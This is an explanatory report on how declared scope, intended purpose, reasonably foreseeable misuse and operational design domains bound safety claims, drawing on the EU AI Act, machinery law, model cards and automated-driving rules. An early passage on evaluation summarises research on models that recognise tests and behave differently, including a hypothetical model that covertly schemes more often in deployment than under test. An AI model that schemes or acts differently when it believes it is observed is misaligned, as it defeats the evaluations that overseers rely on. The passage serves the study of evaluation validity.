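# Intended purpose, foreseeable misuse and operational design domains: what a developer's declared scope commits it to

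## Declared scope, evaluation conditions and safety claims

A developer's declared scope is its statement of the uses, users and conditions its system is for, whatever the statement's legal form. The European Union's AI Act requires such a statement for systems it classes as high-risk. Other statements follow a convention among researchers, such as the intended-use section of a model card, a short document that many developers publish with a model to describe its uses, tests and limits. Makers of automated vehicles declare an operational design domain (ODD), which sets out the roads, speeds and weather in which a car may drive itself.

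Developers also make safety claims, which are statements that a system's risk is acceptable under specified conditions. Those conditions may differ from the ones in the developer's declared scope and the ones under which the system was tested. Lawyers, safety engineers and AI researchers disagree about which set of conditions should limit what a developer can claim, and about what the developer owes when somebody uses the system in some other way.

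### Why a safety claim needs its conditions

Nobody can judge a claim that a car drives itself safely without knowing the driving conditions, because the same car may be safe on a dry motorway at noon and dangerous on an icy lane at night. Safety engineers therefore write the conditions into the claim. Their standard tool is the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use in a given setting. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, trace its formal use to the British nuclear industry in 1965, and quote a definition that requires the system to be "safe for a given application in a given operating environment". The definitions most common in AI research, by Clymer and colleagues and by Buhl and colleagues, also limit the claim, one to deployment "to a particular setting" and the other to deployment "in a given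 way".

Feakins and colleagues argue that AI safety cases, as researchers have adapted them from other industries, rely too heavily on tests at the point of release, whereas those in aviation or nuclear power cover the system from the first design decisions until it goes out of service. This matters for declared scope because customers find new uses after release, and a safety case that nobody revises will then describe conditions that no longer hold.

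Three sets of conditions matter to a safety claim: the declared conditions, the evaluation conditions (the inputs, users, tools, safeguards and settings of the tests) and the conditions of actual use. Different people often determine them. A legal or marketing department may write the declaration, an engineering team may test on whatever data it has, and customers decide how the system is used.

Customers sometimes use a system in ways the developer ruled out. A gap between the declared scope and what the developer tested is less familiar and harder to see from outside. If the declared scope is wider than the testing, a customer can follow every instruction and still rely on a claim that no evidence supports. Testing beyond the declared scope is usually harmless and may be deliberate, since a developer has good reason to test for misuse that it forbids.

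An evaluation may cover the same conditions as deployment but in different proportions. An error rate is an average over a mix of cases, so it depends on those proportions. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026), which uses examples from automated driving, lists a mismatch between the deployment domain and the claimed scope as one of the main ways an evaluation fails. It proposes an "evaluation contract" that would specify the distribution of situations in deployment and the scope of the claim.

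For language models, the evaluation conditions also include the software around the model, called the scaffold. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (2026) reports a test of several models in which the same scaffold raised one model's score on one measure to the maximum and left another model's score unchanged. A result for the bare model, or for the same scaffold with a different model, is therefore weak evidence about the product a customer buys. The paper recommends that evaluators report the exact configuration they tested and state which claims about deployment the evidence supports.

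The fact that a test is under way is an especially hard condition to hold constant. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, concerns tests of whether a model behaves as its developers want in simulated deployments. Such tests lose value if the model recognises the simulation and behaves differently as a result. The study distinguishes suspicion raised by the task from suspicion raised by the test's artificial surroundings. A high-stakes task may look like a test, but if the same tasks occur in deployment, the model would be equally suspicious there, so the evidence still applies. Clues in the artificial surroundings are more damaging because they disappear in real use.

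*The Evaluation Differential* (2026) examines how a gap between test and deployment behaviour affects different kinds of claims. In its hypothetical example, a model schemes (covertly pursues its own aims) in 5% of test runs, and the developer claims a rate of at most 10% in deployment. If other evidence indicates that test-like surroundings suppress scheming by 20 percentage points, the deployment rate is about 25% and the claim fails, even though the test rate was below 10%. An existence claim, such as "the model can do this under the condition we observed", would still hold. Claims about how often a behaviour occurs are more vulnerable, and a developer usually needs them to call a system safe within its declared scope.

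### The terms of the AI Act

The Act places duties on particular parties, including providers and deployers. The European Commission's *Article 3* page defines a provider as a party that develops an AI system or a general-purpose AI model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name or trademark. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes. A general-purpose AI model can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and be built into many different systems.

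The Act applies its detailed safety requirements to high-risk AI systems. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), which are not binding, describe two ways a system can fall into this class. It may be a regulated product, or a safety component of one, if the product needs a third-party assessment. Or its use may appear in Annex III, a list of sensitive uses that includes recruitment. Either way, the classification depends largely on what the provider intends the system for. General-purpose models come under a separate scheme. According to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025), the law regulates systems by the risks they pose and general-purpose models by their capabilities.

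Most of the high-risk rules do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, moved their start to 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and 2 August 2028 for regulated products. It did not change the definitions of intended purpose and reasonably foreseeable misuse.

### Four terms side by side

Those two definitions are in Article 3 of the Act. The definition of the ODD comes from SAE J3016, an engineering standard for automated driving, and is reproduced in BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023). The out-of-scope section is part of the original design for model cards, which *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed as records of one or two pages.

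| Term | Found in | What it describes | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended purpose | AI Act, Article 3(12) | A use | The use the provider intends, including "the specific context and conditions of use", as stated in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation |
| Reasonably foreseeable misuse | AI Act, Article 3(13) | A departure from that use | Use outside the intended purpose that may result from foreseeable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems |
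| Operational design domain | SAE J3016 | A set of operating conditions | The specific conditions in which a driving system should function by design, such as area, weather, time of day and traffic |
| Out-of-scope use | Model cards | An exclusion | A use that the developer says the model is not for |

The definition of intended purpose includes the context and conditions of use, so in principle the legal term can carry as much detail as an ODD. According to the European Commission's *Article 13* page, the instructions that accompany a high-risk system must state its intended purpose, the accuracy the provider found in testing and any foreseeable circumstances that could change that accuracy. "When appropriate", they must also cover performance for particular groups of people and specifications for the input data. One provider could respond with a page of measured limits, while another might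 try a single sentence, because the definition sets no minimum level of detail. The draft guidelines do, however, ask for a description that leaves no ambiguity about scope.

Reasonably foreseeable misuse does not require bad intent. A customer who in good faith uses a product slightly beyond its declared purpose fits the definition. The term cannot be applied until the provider has declared a purpose, and each time the provider widens that purpose, some misuse becomes ordinary use.

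An ODD can be concrete. Standardland's *ODD* entry gives the example of a vehicle that operates only within a mapped area, in daylight, at no more than 25 miles per hour. ASAM, a standards association for vehicle development, cites a motorway system limited to four-lane divided roads in dry conditions. The SAE definition refers to the conditions a system's designers intended it for, but ASAM describes the ODD as the environment in which a vehicle "can drive safely", a factual claim that needs evidence. The University of York's *1.1.2 Defining the operating environment* guidance requires the developer to show that the vehicle is safe within the defined conditions, detects when they cease to hold, and then reaches a safe state.

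*Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (Christensen, Köster and colleagues, 2026) reports that the operational design domain (ODD) began with cars, but that the European aviation safety agency extends the idea to any AI-based system. The paper adds that an ODD is always an approximation of real conditions. An ODD can also be unlimited, as it is for a car at level 5, the highest level of automation, under the international standard in iTeh Standards' listing *Road Vehicles — Test scenarios for automated driving systems*.

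What developers list as out-of-scope uses has changed since Mitchell and colleagues introduced the category. They took inspiration from warning labels on food and toys, and their examples were technical, such as a warning against text shorter than 100 tokens (the word fragments a language model reads). *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (2026) now asks for "potential misuse cases" under the same heading, so one list may include both inputs the model handles badly and acts the developer disapproves of. *Documenting Ethical Considerations in Open Source AI Models* (2024) found other kinds of entries. The card for Falcon-180B, an open language model, puts production use "without adequate assessment of risks and mitigation" out of scope, which excludes careless deployment more than any particular use.

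Another weakness of using a list of exclusions as a boundary is that it leaves the status of everything else unclear. An ODD lists the conditions that are included, so any other condition is outside the domain, whether or not anyone thought of it.

### A tool that ranks job applications

Suppose a company sells a tool that ranks job applications by how well they fit a job description. An employer uploads the description and the applications, and a recruiter uses the ranking to decide whom to interview. The company licenses a general-purpose language model from another developer and adds its own instructions and scoring. Before release, it tested the tool on English-language applications for software jobs in Ireland.

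Under the Act, the company is the provider of the system, each employer is a deployer, and the other developer is the provider of the general-purpose model. The tool is high-risk. The European Commission's *Employment* page gives a very similar product as an example and places it in Annex III even though recruiters can override the ranking, because the ranking is still a primary input to the decision.

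The company could declare its scope as an intended purpose, in the instructions for use:

> The system ranks applications for software jobs in Ireland by how well they match a job description. It helps recruiters draw up a shortlist. Applications must be in English. A recruiter must read each application before rejecting it.

In a model card the same scope might read:

The system's primary intended use is ranking English-language applications for software jobs, and its primary intended users are recruiters hiring in Ireland. The declared scope excludes applications in other languages, jobs outside software, and rejecting applicants without human review.

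And written in the manner of an ODD:

The tool ranks applicants for jobs in software development, testing or maintenance that are based in Ireland, and applications must be in English. Its input is one job description and one CV per applicant, as text, with each CV between 200 and 2,000 words. The operator is a recruiter with access to every application. If any of these conditions fails, the tool gives no ranking and alerts the recruiter.

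The three texts largely agree on language, occupation and country, and on those points they match the tests. The ODD version adds limits that software could check, and a response for when they are breached. A sales claim could easily make the declaration much broader than the evidence supports. If the company's website promised a tool for "any role, in any language", that promise would also count towards the intended purpose, because the legal definition includes sales material.

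Use can also change while every declaration stays the same. An employer that opens an office in Berlin and uploads applications in German has left the declared scope. But suppose that most applicants in Dublin begin to write their CVs with a chatbot. Their applications are still in English, for software jobs, in Ireland and of the right length, so they fall inside all three declarations. If the company collected its test data before chatbot-written CVs became common, it has little evidence about how well the tool ranks these applications.

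### Four views and the questions between them

People who accept all of these definitions still disagree about what should limit a safety claim. Some say the provider's declared purpose should set the limit. Others would use measurable operating conditions, as engineers do for automated cars. Some take the more modest view that scope statements are information for users, while sceptics argue that general-purpose models have no purpose that can limit a safety claim.

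They disagree about whether a developer can reduce its duties by declaring a narrower purpose and whether the tests cover the declared conditions. They also disagree about whether anyone can write and enforce operating conditions for a general-purpose model, and about what the developer must do when use goes outside the declaration.

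## The view that the provider's declared purpose sets the boundary

The idea that a product's declared purpose should limit its safety claim is much older than AI. In European product-safety law, the maker states what its product is for, tests it for that purpose, warns buyers about predictable misuse and is responsible for safety in both cases. Its safety claim covers the declared purpose and the mistakes and shortcuts that a sensible maker would foresee. The AI Act extends this approach to high-risk AI systems.

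The main argument for this approach is that the maker knows the product best. The company in the earlier example, which sells a tool for ranking job applications, knows which applications it tested the tool on and where the rankings were poor. An employer sees only the finished list. The company can also change the design. If the tool misjudges CVs in German, the company can make it refuse to process them with one software change. Otherwise, hundreds of employers would each have to teach their recruiters not to upload them.

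A declared purpose also provides a standard for measuring a system's performance. One employer may want a ranking that misses no plausible candidate, while another wants only five good applicants and does not mind missing others. The same ranking could work well for the second employer and badly for the first. The Act, as reproduced in AGORA's *EU AI Act* (2024), defines a system's "performance" as its ability to achieve its intended purpose, so under that definition nobody can say how well a system performs until its provider has said what it is for.

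If the declared purpose alone set the boundary, a maker could approve a short list of uses and disclaim everything else. Product-safety law addresses this through the concept of foreseeable misuse, which requires the maker to plan for how people will actually use the product as well as for the use described in the manual. A warning in the manual does not end the maker's responsibility if everyone in the trade knows that users ignore it.

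### Machinery and medical devices

The European Union's *Directive 2006/42/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2006), on the safety of machinery, defines intended use as use that follows the instructions, and reasonably foreseeable misuse as use that is not intended in the instructions but may result from "readily predictable human behaviour". Reaching past a guard to clear a jam is reasonably foreseeable misuse, because it goes against the instructions but any manufacturer knows that some workers will do it.

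The directive requires the manufacturer to start its risk assessment by determining the limits of the machinery, which include foreseeable misuse as well as intended use. The manufacturer then identifies the hazards, estimates how likely and how severe the injuries would be, and decides whether to reduce the risk. To reduce it, the manufacturer must first design out as much of the danger as possible, then add protection such as guards against what is left, and only then warn users about the remaining risk. It therefore cannot rely on a warning label in place of a guard it could have fitted. If an abnormal use would be dangerous, the manufacturer must build the machine to prevent that use.

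A recital to the EU directive also limits the putting into service of machinery to its intended purpose or a reasonably foreseeable one, so a manufacturer does not have to prepare for uses that nobody could have predicted.

ISO/IEC Guide 51, which advises the committees that write international safety standards, defines foreseeable misuse in nearly the same words as the directive. Medical-device law is the closer model for intended purpose. The EU's 2017 Medical Devices Regulation defines a device's purpose by its label, instructions and promotional material, and by the manufacturer's clinical evaluation. The AI Act's definition likewise includes sales material and technical documents as well as the instructions.

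Older fields have also found that some uses are neither intended nor misuse. The Czech standards office, ÚNMZ, calls these "other expected use" in its guidance for standards writers. Its example is medical equipment, where "intended use" means only the medical use, and a wider term, "normal use", also includes activities such as maintenance. The AI Act has no such middle category. An employer might run last year's applications through the ranking tool to see whether it would have picked the people who turned out well. The employer would not be drawing up a shortlist, but few people would call this misuse.

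The AI Act changed the machinery definition of misuse in ways that matter for software. It replaced "readily predictable" behaviour with "reasonably foreseeable" behaviour, which is arguably a little wider. It also added interaction with other systems, including other AI systems, which a maker of saws seldom has to consider. Suppose an employer connects the ranking tool to personnel software that automatically sends a rejection to everyone in the bottom half. The combination removes the reading that the instructions require, even though no recruiter decided to skip it.

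The Act is weaker than the machinery directive on prevention. The directive requires manufacturers to build machines so as to prevent dangerous abnormal use. The Act requires providers of high-risk systems to reduce risks through design "in as far as technically feasible", which leaves more room for argument. Some difference is understandable, because a manufacturer can shape a part to fit only one way round, while software that accepts free text has no equivalent safeguard.

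### One declaration, article by article

Suppose the company declares the narrow purpose set out earlier: ranking English-language applications for software jobs in Ireland, with a recruiter reading any application before rejecting it. Once the high-risk rules apply, that declaration will affect the company's duties under several articles of the Act. Some articles require the company to test, others to disclose, and others only to take the purpose into account.

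Under the general rule on the European Commission's *Article 8* page, a high-risk system must meet the Act's requirements "taking into account" its intended purpose and the state of the art. This duty to consider the intended purpose lets the company argue that a tool for Irish software jobs does not need to be accurate on German applications for nursing jobs, but it does not by itself oblige the company to test anything.

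Article 9 is much more demanding. According to the European Commission's *Article 9* page, the provider must run a risk management process throughout the system's life. The provider must identify the risks of intended use, evaluate the risks of both intended use and foreseeable misuse, add any risks found in data collected after sale, and adopt measures in response. The article covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or adequate technical information. The order of measures is the same as in machinery law, with design first, then control measures, then information and training for deployers.

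The steps are not fully consistent, because the clause on adopting measures refers back only to the risks of intended use. Read literally, the steps would require the company to evaluate the risk that employers reject applicants unread, but allow it to do nothing about that risk. However, a later paragraph of the same article requires the provider's measures to reduce the risks identified and evaluated in all the earlier steps, including the risks of misuse. This broader reading fits the machinery tradition and gives the evaluation of misuse a purpose. A provider could still cite the clause on adopting measures in support of the narrower reading, and the 2026 amendment left its wording unchanged.

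Article 9 also contains the clearest duty to test. Before sale, the provider must test the system against predefined metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" appropriate to the intended purpose. The company might decide, for example, that the tool passes only if at least 95% of the applicants whom experienced recruiters would interview appear in the top half of the list. Setting the figure in advance stops the company from choosing a threshold to fit the results.

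The article's wording supports a duty to test across the declared conditions, though no sentence states that duty outright. Tests must ensure that the system performs consistently for its intended purpose, and the definition of that purpose includes the specific context and conditions of use. If the company had declared "any role, in any language" and tested only software job applications from Ireland, it would struggle to show consistent performance for what it declared. The provider may still decide how many cases to sample and from where.

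The duty to test under foreseeable misuse is less direct. The provider must evaluate the risks of such misuse and use testing to find the most suitable risk management measures, but the test thresholds relate only to the intended purpose. The company could perhaps evaluate the risk of employers rejecting applicants unread without running a test, by estimating how many good applicants the tool places near the bottom. Other kinds of misuse, such as uploading CVs in German, would be hard to evaluate seriously without one.

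According to the European Commission's *Article 11* page, the provider must write technical documentation before sale, keep it up to date and use it to demonstrate compliance. The required contents, listed on the Commission's *Annex IV* page, include the intended purpose, the test procedures, the main characteristics of the test data, and test reports dated and signed by the people responsible. The provider must also give the accuracy it expects for the intended purpose and explain why its metrics suit the system.

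This duty requires disclosure to authorities and the bodies that assess products, not to customers. It could still do a lot of good, because the declaration and a description of the test data are in the same file, so an inspector can compare them. It is less certain how much detail smaller companies will have to give. The Act lets small and medium-sized companies supply the Annex IV information in simplified form, on a template that the Commission must draw up. The 2026 amendment extended this option to small mid-caps, which are somewhat larger firms.

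Article 13 requires the instructions given to customers to state both the accuracy found in testing and the accuracy "which can be expected", in the words of the European Commission's text. The expected accuracy is a forecast about use after sale, so a company could report its test score truthfully and still mislead employers if it had good reason to expect worse results in their offices. The instructions must also describe known or foreseeable circumstances, in intended use or foreseeable misuse, that may create risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. Once the company learns that many applicants now write their CVs with a chatbot, and that this may affect the rankings, it has something to disclose even though every CV still falls within its declared scope.

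Disclosing a poor result does not make the system acceptable. The rule on the European Commission's *Article 15* page requires the system to achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently throughout its life. A ranking tool no better than chance would presumably fail this requirement, however honestly the instructions described it. Article 15 also requires the instructions to declare the accuracy levels, but the duty to test is in Article 9. Because Article 15 does not mention the intended purpose, a reader has to consult Article 8 to learn what the accuracy should be appropriate to. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies further legal shortcomings in the provisions on robustness and cybersecurity.

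The declaration also binds the customer. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, deployers must take measures to ensure they follow the system's instructions for use. As far as they control the input data, they must also ensure that it is relevant and sufficiently representative for the intended purpose. An employer that uploads German applications from its new Berlin office would breach both duties. The case is less clear for an employer whose Dublin applicants have started using chatbots to write their applications, because the employer controls which applications it uploads but not how people write them.

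Article 26 adds no duty for the provider to test anything, but it evidently allows for systems that are unsafe even when used according to the instructions, which suggests that the declared purpose may be the wrong boundary. A deployer that has reason to think a system presents a risk when used this way must tell the provider and the authorities and stop using it.

The European Commission's *Article 72* page sets out the provider's duty, after sale, to collect and analyse data on how the system performs throughout its lifetime and to evaluate whether it still complies. This data comes from actual use, so it may cover conditions that the original tests missed. Because the Act defines performance by reference to the intended purpose, the article most clearly covers use within the declared scope. Evidence of other uses can still enter the risk assessment, because Article 9 requires the provider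 to evaluate "other risks possibly arising" from the same data. The provider may not see much of that data unless deployers share it, and the Act's wording is only that they "may" provide it. How strict the duty is will depend partly on guidance and a template that the Commission must adopt by 2 September 2027.

The case for letting the declared purpose limit a safety claim therefore depends mainly on Article 9, the only provision that plainly obliges the provider to test the system for that purpose before selling it. The other provisions make the declaration visible, hold customers to it and keep it under review.

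### What applies now

Almost none of this binds the company yet, because the high-risk rules do not apply to recruitment tools until December 2027, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. One reason for the delay was that national authorities and assessment bodies were not ready and harmonised standards for the high-risk requirements did not exist, as the Commission found when it consulted companies and others about the Act.

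Machinery, where much of the approach began, is now treated separately. *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026), the law firm Goodwin's account of the amendment, explains that the Act's requirements will be added to the EU's newer machinery regulation through a separate legal act, due by 2 August 2028.

It is unclear when the duty to monitor systems after sale takes effect. The amended text in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application* defers the first three sections of Chapter III, which contain Articles 8, 9, 11, 13, 15 and 26. The monitoring duty is in Article 72, which belongs to Chapter IX. The deferral does not mention that chapter, so Article 72 has formally applied since the Act's general start date of 2 August 2026. In practice it probably has nothing to apply to, because the rules that classify a system as high-risk are also deferred.

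The definitions of intended purpose and foreseeable misuse have applied since February 2025, and they already have some effect outside the high-risk rules. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces one example, a ban on certain sexual deepfake systems that has been in force since 2 December 2026 and depends partly on foreseeable misuse.

### The complaint that the terms are too vague

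Many companies and their lawyers object that nobody can plan around such loosely worded duties. The *EU AI Act Handbook* (2025), by the law firm White & Case, points out that the definition of reasonably foreseeable misuse depends on an intended purpose, and argues that it does not specify whether the intention is the provider's, the deployer's or somebody else's. The handbook adds that the Act does not specify whether anyone must state the intention in advance, or whether a regulator may infer "oblique intent", lawyers' term for a result that a person foresaw as practically certain but did not aim at.

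The first part of this complaint is wrong. Article 3(12), which comes immediately before the definition that White & Case criticises, defines intended purpose as the use for which a system is "intended by the provider". If an employer buys the ranking tool to decide whom to dismiss, the employer's intention does not change the tool's intended purpose under the Act.

The EU AI Act defines a system's intended purpose as the use "as specified in the information supplied by the provider", so a regulator looks first at the instructions, sales material and technical documentation. The provider must write the technical documentation before sale. The Commission's draft guidelines on classification, from May 2026, go further. Mondaq's *EU AI Act* (2026) reports that they require the provider to assess the intended use before it places the system on the market. Mondaq's *Draft EU Guidelines Clarify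 When AI Systems Are High-Risk* (2026) reports that they call for a clear and consistent purpose across documentation, instructions, contracts and marketing. The guidelines are not binding, but authorities will probably follow them.

White & Case's point about oblique intent is stronger. Suppose the ranking company knows that most of its customers reject applicants without reading their applications, and it profits from this but never encourages it in writing. This use would probably count as foreseeable misuse rather than part of the intended purpose, because the definition depends on what the provider supplied in writing. The distinction matters because the duty to test is more explicit for the intended purpose. It also bears on the separate dispute over whether a developer can reduce its duties by declaring a narrow purpose.

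The more serious vagueness is in words of degree. The Act does not specify how likely a misuse must be before it is reasonably foreseeable, what accuracy is appropriate for a ranking tool, or how much remaining risk is acceptable. Defenders of the product-safety approach can reply that machinery law has always used such words, and that engineers could work with them because harmonised standards supplied the detail, such as how far a guard must stand from a moving blade. A maker that follows a harmonised standard, meaning one whose reference the EU has published in its Official Journal, is presumed to comply with the matching legal requirements.

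For AI, that detail is mostly missing. Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026) reports that the Commission announced the first harmonised standard under the Act on 19 October 2026. The standard, EN 18286, covers quality management, meaning how a provider organises its work. It does not specify what level of risk or accuracy is acceptable.

CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), the standard closest to Article 9, is still a draft, which the two European standards organisations issued for comment in May 2026. It repeats the Act's definitions and adds notes to them. Under one note, foreseeable misuse can be intentional or unintentional, so it includes both a recruiter who skips the reading to save time and one who misunderstands the instructions. Another note extends foreseeable behaviour to "all types of relevant users", which would stop a provider from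 planning only for careful experts.

The draft also helps clarify the awkward wording of Article 9. It requires providers to set criteria for acceptable risk that cover both the intended purpose and foreseeable misuse, and a note on real-world testing applies both to the overall remaining risk. A provider that followed the draft could not evaluate misuse and then leave it out of the final judgement. The draft is less strict about test conditions, noting that the conditions of use can significantly affect measured performance but only that a provider "can" state them explicitly.

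It has separate clauses on identifying the intended purpose and identifying foreseeable misuse, and it borrows heavily from medical-device standards. It takes its definition of risk management from ISO/IEC Guide 63, a guide to safety in those standards, and its definition of a risk management file from ISO 14971, the main risk standard for medical devices.

The draft requires providers to establish objective criteria for acceptable risk "but does not specify acceptable risk levels". That is a reasonable choice for a standard that has to cover both recruitment tools and border control, but a provider must look elsewhere for those levels, perhaps to a later standard for its own field. The text may also change. According to DIN (2026), the German standards institute, public comment on the draft in Germany closed only on 11 November. On 27 November the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to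 enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) called on the Commission to make this work more transparent. The request matters because the committees' choices will give practical meaning to terms that the legislature left open.

The comparison with machinery has another weakness. The safe distance between a guard and a blade depends on the length of a human arm, which engineers can measure. No comparable measurement shows how often a ranking tool may wrongly place women below men before the risk to their rights becomes unacceptable. The draft's annex on setting criteria for fundamental rights is informative, which in a standard means that it contains no requirements. For now, the provider would declare the tool's purpose, choose the thresholds for its tests and decide what risk is acceptable. An authority that disagreed would have little basis for its objection except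 the word "appropriate".

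## The view that measurable operating conditions set the boundary

Engineers who build automated vehicles and aircraft limit a safety claim to conditions that somebody can measure, and try to avoid relying on words like "appropriate". For example, a test team can produce rain of 5 millimetres an hour on a track, and a sensor can measure it during a journey, whereas "good weather" is too vague to check.

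Under this approach, every condition in a declared scope should meet three requirements. Two people looking at the same road should agree on whether the condition holds, the developer should be able to test the system under it, and the system should be able to recognise when it stops holding. Declared purposes often fail the third requirement. The ranking tool's safety claim depends on recruiters reading each application before rejecting it, but the tool cannot detect whether they do. An engineer who took this view would make the software record which applications the recruiter opened, or stop counting the reading as a safeguard.

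### Writing an ODD

The SAE definition of an ODD, as reproduced by BSI, applies to a driving automation system "or feature thereof", so a single car can have one ODD for parking and another for motorways. A note adds that an ODD may require certain traffic or road characteristics to be present or absent. SAE International's *J3016* (2021) gives the example of a traffic-jam feature that drives only in dense motorway traffic and needs a human driver once the traffic clears. The clear road is outside the feature's domain even though many drivers would find it easier.

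Declaring an ODD for an automated driving system is a substantial commitment. According to the UN's rules on driver assistance, in the text published by the European Union, only an automated driving system can manage all the situations reasonably expected within its ODD without the driver's help. An assistance system also has operating boundaries, but it may fail to recognise some conditions, and the driver stays in control throughout.

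ISO 34503, an international standard from 2023, defines terms for operating conditions and sorts them into three groups. Scenery covers the fixed surroundings, such as road type, lanes, junctions and tunnels. Environmental conditions include weather, light and airborne particles such as smoke. Dynamic elements are the other road users and the vehicle itself, including its speed.

The following ODD for a motorway feature is illustrative. It describes no real product, and a real one would be much longer.

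| Group | Condition | Limit | How the car recognises it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenery | Road | Mapped motorway with a central barrier and at least two lanes each way | Map and satellite position |
| Scenery | Roadworks | None within 1 km ahead | Map updates and cameras |
| Environment | Rain | At most 5 mm per hour | Rain sensor |
| Environment | Visibility | At least 150 m | Cameras and laser scanner |
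| Environment | Air temperature | Above 3 °C | Thermometer |
| Environment | Light | Day or night | Light sensor |
| Dynamic elements | Own speed | At most 110 km/h | Wheel sensors |
| Dynamic elements | Pedestrians and cyclists | None on the carriageway | Cameras and radar |

The limits depend on one another. At 110 km/h the car covers about 30.6 metres a second. Suppose it takes half a second to react to a stationary obstacle and then brakes at 4 metres per second squared. Its stopping distance in metres is:

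30.6 × 0.5 + 30.6² ÷ (2 × 4) ≈ 132

A visibility limit of 150 metres leaves a margin of 18 metres over the stopping distance. At 130 km/h, the stopping distance is about 181 metres. A manufacturer that raised the speed limit to 130 km/h without raising the visibility limit would have declared a domain in which the car could not always stop for an obstacle it had just seen. An outsider can find that mistake from the table, but not from a statement that the feature is "for motorway driving".

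### From conditions to tests

A test team can get much of what it needs to write scenarios from the ODD. The team starts with an event, such as a lorry cutting in ahead of the car, takes from the ODD the range of conditions in which that event could happen, and picks specific values. Four speeds, three levels of rain, three levels of visibility and two of light give 4 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 72 versions of the event, without varying how sharply the lorry cuts in. Fifty such events would produce 3,600 tests. A manufacturer would run most of them in simulation and use track and road tests to check that the simulator is accurate.

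Values near the limits deserve extra testing. The team would test the car in rain of 5 millimetres an hour, and then in slightly heavier rain to check whether it detects that it has left its domain. The grid also makes omissions easy for an inspector to spot, because the cells for rain at night will be empty if the manufacturer never tested the car in those conditions.

Measurable conditions help a developer decide where to test, but somebody still has to decide how much testing is enough. Draft UN rules for automated driving require manufacturers to address "reasonably foreseeable" situations. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers in the United States, objected that the rules give no guidance on how many scenarios are sufficient, which leaves an effectively infinite number of possible tests. White & Case makes a similar complaint about the AI Act.

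An ODD does not capture some changes on the road. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) records that WMG, a department of the University of Warwick, proposed correcting draft UN guidance because an ODD does not define traffic behaviour. An ODD can specify traffic density and vehicle types. If human drivers learned that automated cars always give way and began to cut in more sharply, every condition in the ODD would still hold, but the old tests would be a poorer guide to the car's safety. The ranking company has the same problem when applicants use chatbots to write their CVs.

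Newer driving systems also make it harder to generalise from a grid of tests. In October 2026 Japan asked the UN's drafting group to consider end-to-end systems, in which a single AI model performs the whole driving task. According to GlobalAutoRegs, Japan's concerns included limited insight into the model's decisions and difficulty reproducing its behaviour. Tests at 80 km/h and 100 km/h are good evidence about 90 km/h only if the system behaves similarly in between. Engineers can more easily defend that assumption when they understand the system's separate parts.

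### Leaving the domain

A car can anticipate some exits from its ODD. Its map may show that the motorway ends in three kilometres, but a fog bank may arrive with little warning. French law requires the system to ask the driver to take over when its conditions of use no longer hold, and also when it anticipates that they probably will not hold for the rest of a manoeuvre. DGITM (2022), a directorate of the French transport ministry, quotes this rule in its guide to describing ODDs.

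Under J3016, a Level 3 system does all the driving within its ODD but relies on a person who is ready to take over. After it prompts that person to intervene, it must be able to keep driving for at least several seconds. The person then drives on or brings the car to a "minimal risk condition", a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash. A Level 4 system must be able to reach that condition without human help, for example by parking on the hard shoulder.

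A Level 3 system therefore needs a way to handle a user who does not take over when asked. J3016 describes a function that automatically brings the vehicle to a controlled stop in its path. GlobalAutoRegs reports that China's national standard GB 44721:2026 requires a Level 3 system to perform a minimum-risk manoeuvre if the user fails to take over. The standard applies to new vehicle types from 1 July 2027.

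Suppose the motorway feature in the table is a Level 3 system and meets fog that cuts visibility to 80 metres. If the driver needs ten seconds to take over, the car would travel about 306 metres at 110 km/h before the driver had control. With the braking figures used earlier, the system would have to slow the car to about 84 km/h, while outside its ODD, to be able to stop within 80 metres.

J3016 allows a system to operate temporarily outside its ODD while it performs the fallback. That period includes some of the most dangerous seconds of the journey, so the safety claim and the tests behind it must also cover the system's exit from the declared domain. A developer writing a model card, by contrast, can list a use as out of scope without explaining what the model will do when somebody tries it.

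### The UN rules adopted in June 2026

On 24 June 2026 the UN's vehicle-regulation forum adopted the first international rules for fully driverless systems, as Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports. The rules come as two parallel texts because countries belong to different treaties. UN Regulation No. 185 suits countries where an authority approves each type of vehicle before it is sold, as in the EU. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 also accommodates countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

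Neither text binds manufacturers by itself yet. A notice that the United Nations (2026) issued on 30 July describes Regulation No. 185 as still a draft, although early reports expected the rules to take effect within about a month. Countries have six months to object, and the regulation will then take effect unless more than one-fifth of them do. Each country must decide how to bring the global regulation into its own law, according to the *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) from NHTSA, the American road-safety agency. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Sidley, says the United States will almost certainly not copy the text into its regulations.

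Sidley's analysis covers the January 2026 draft. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the drafting group had accepted only minor amendments to that draft by May. Under the draft, the manufacturer must describe the ODD's geographic limits, road types and condition, speed limits, weather, light and other traffic. The description therefore includes all three groups in ISO 34503.

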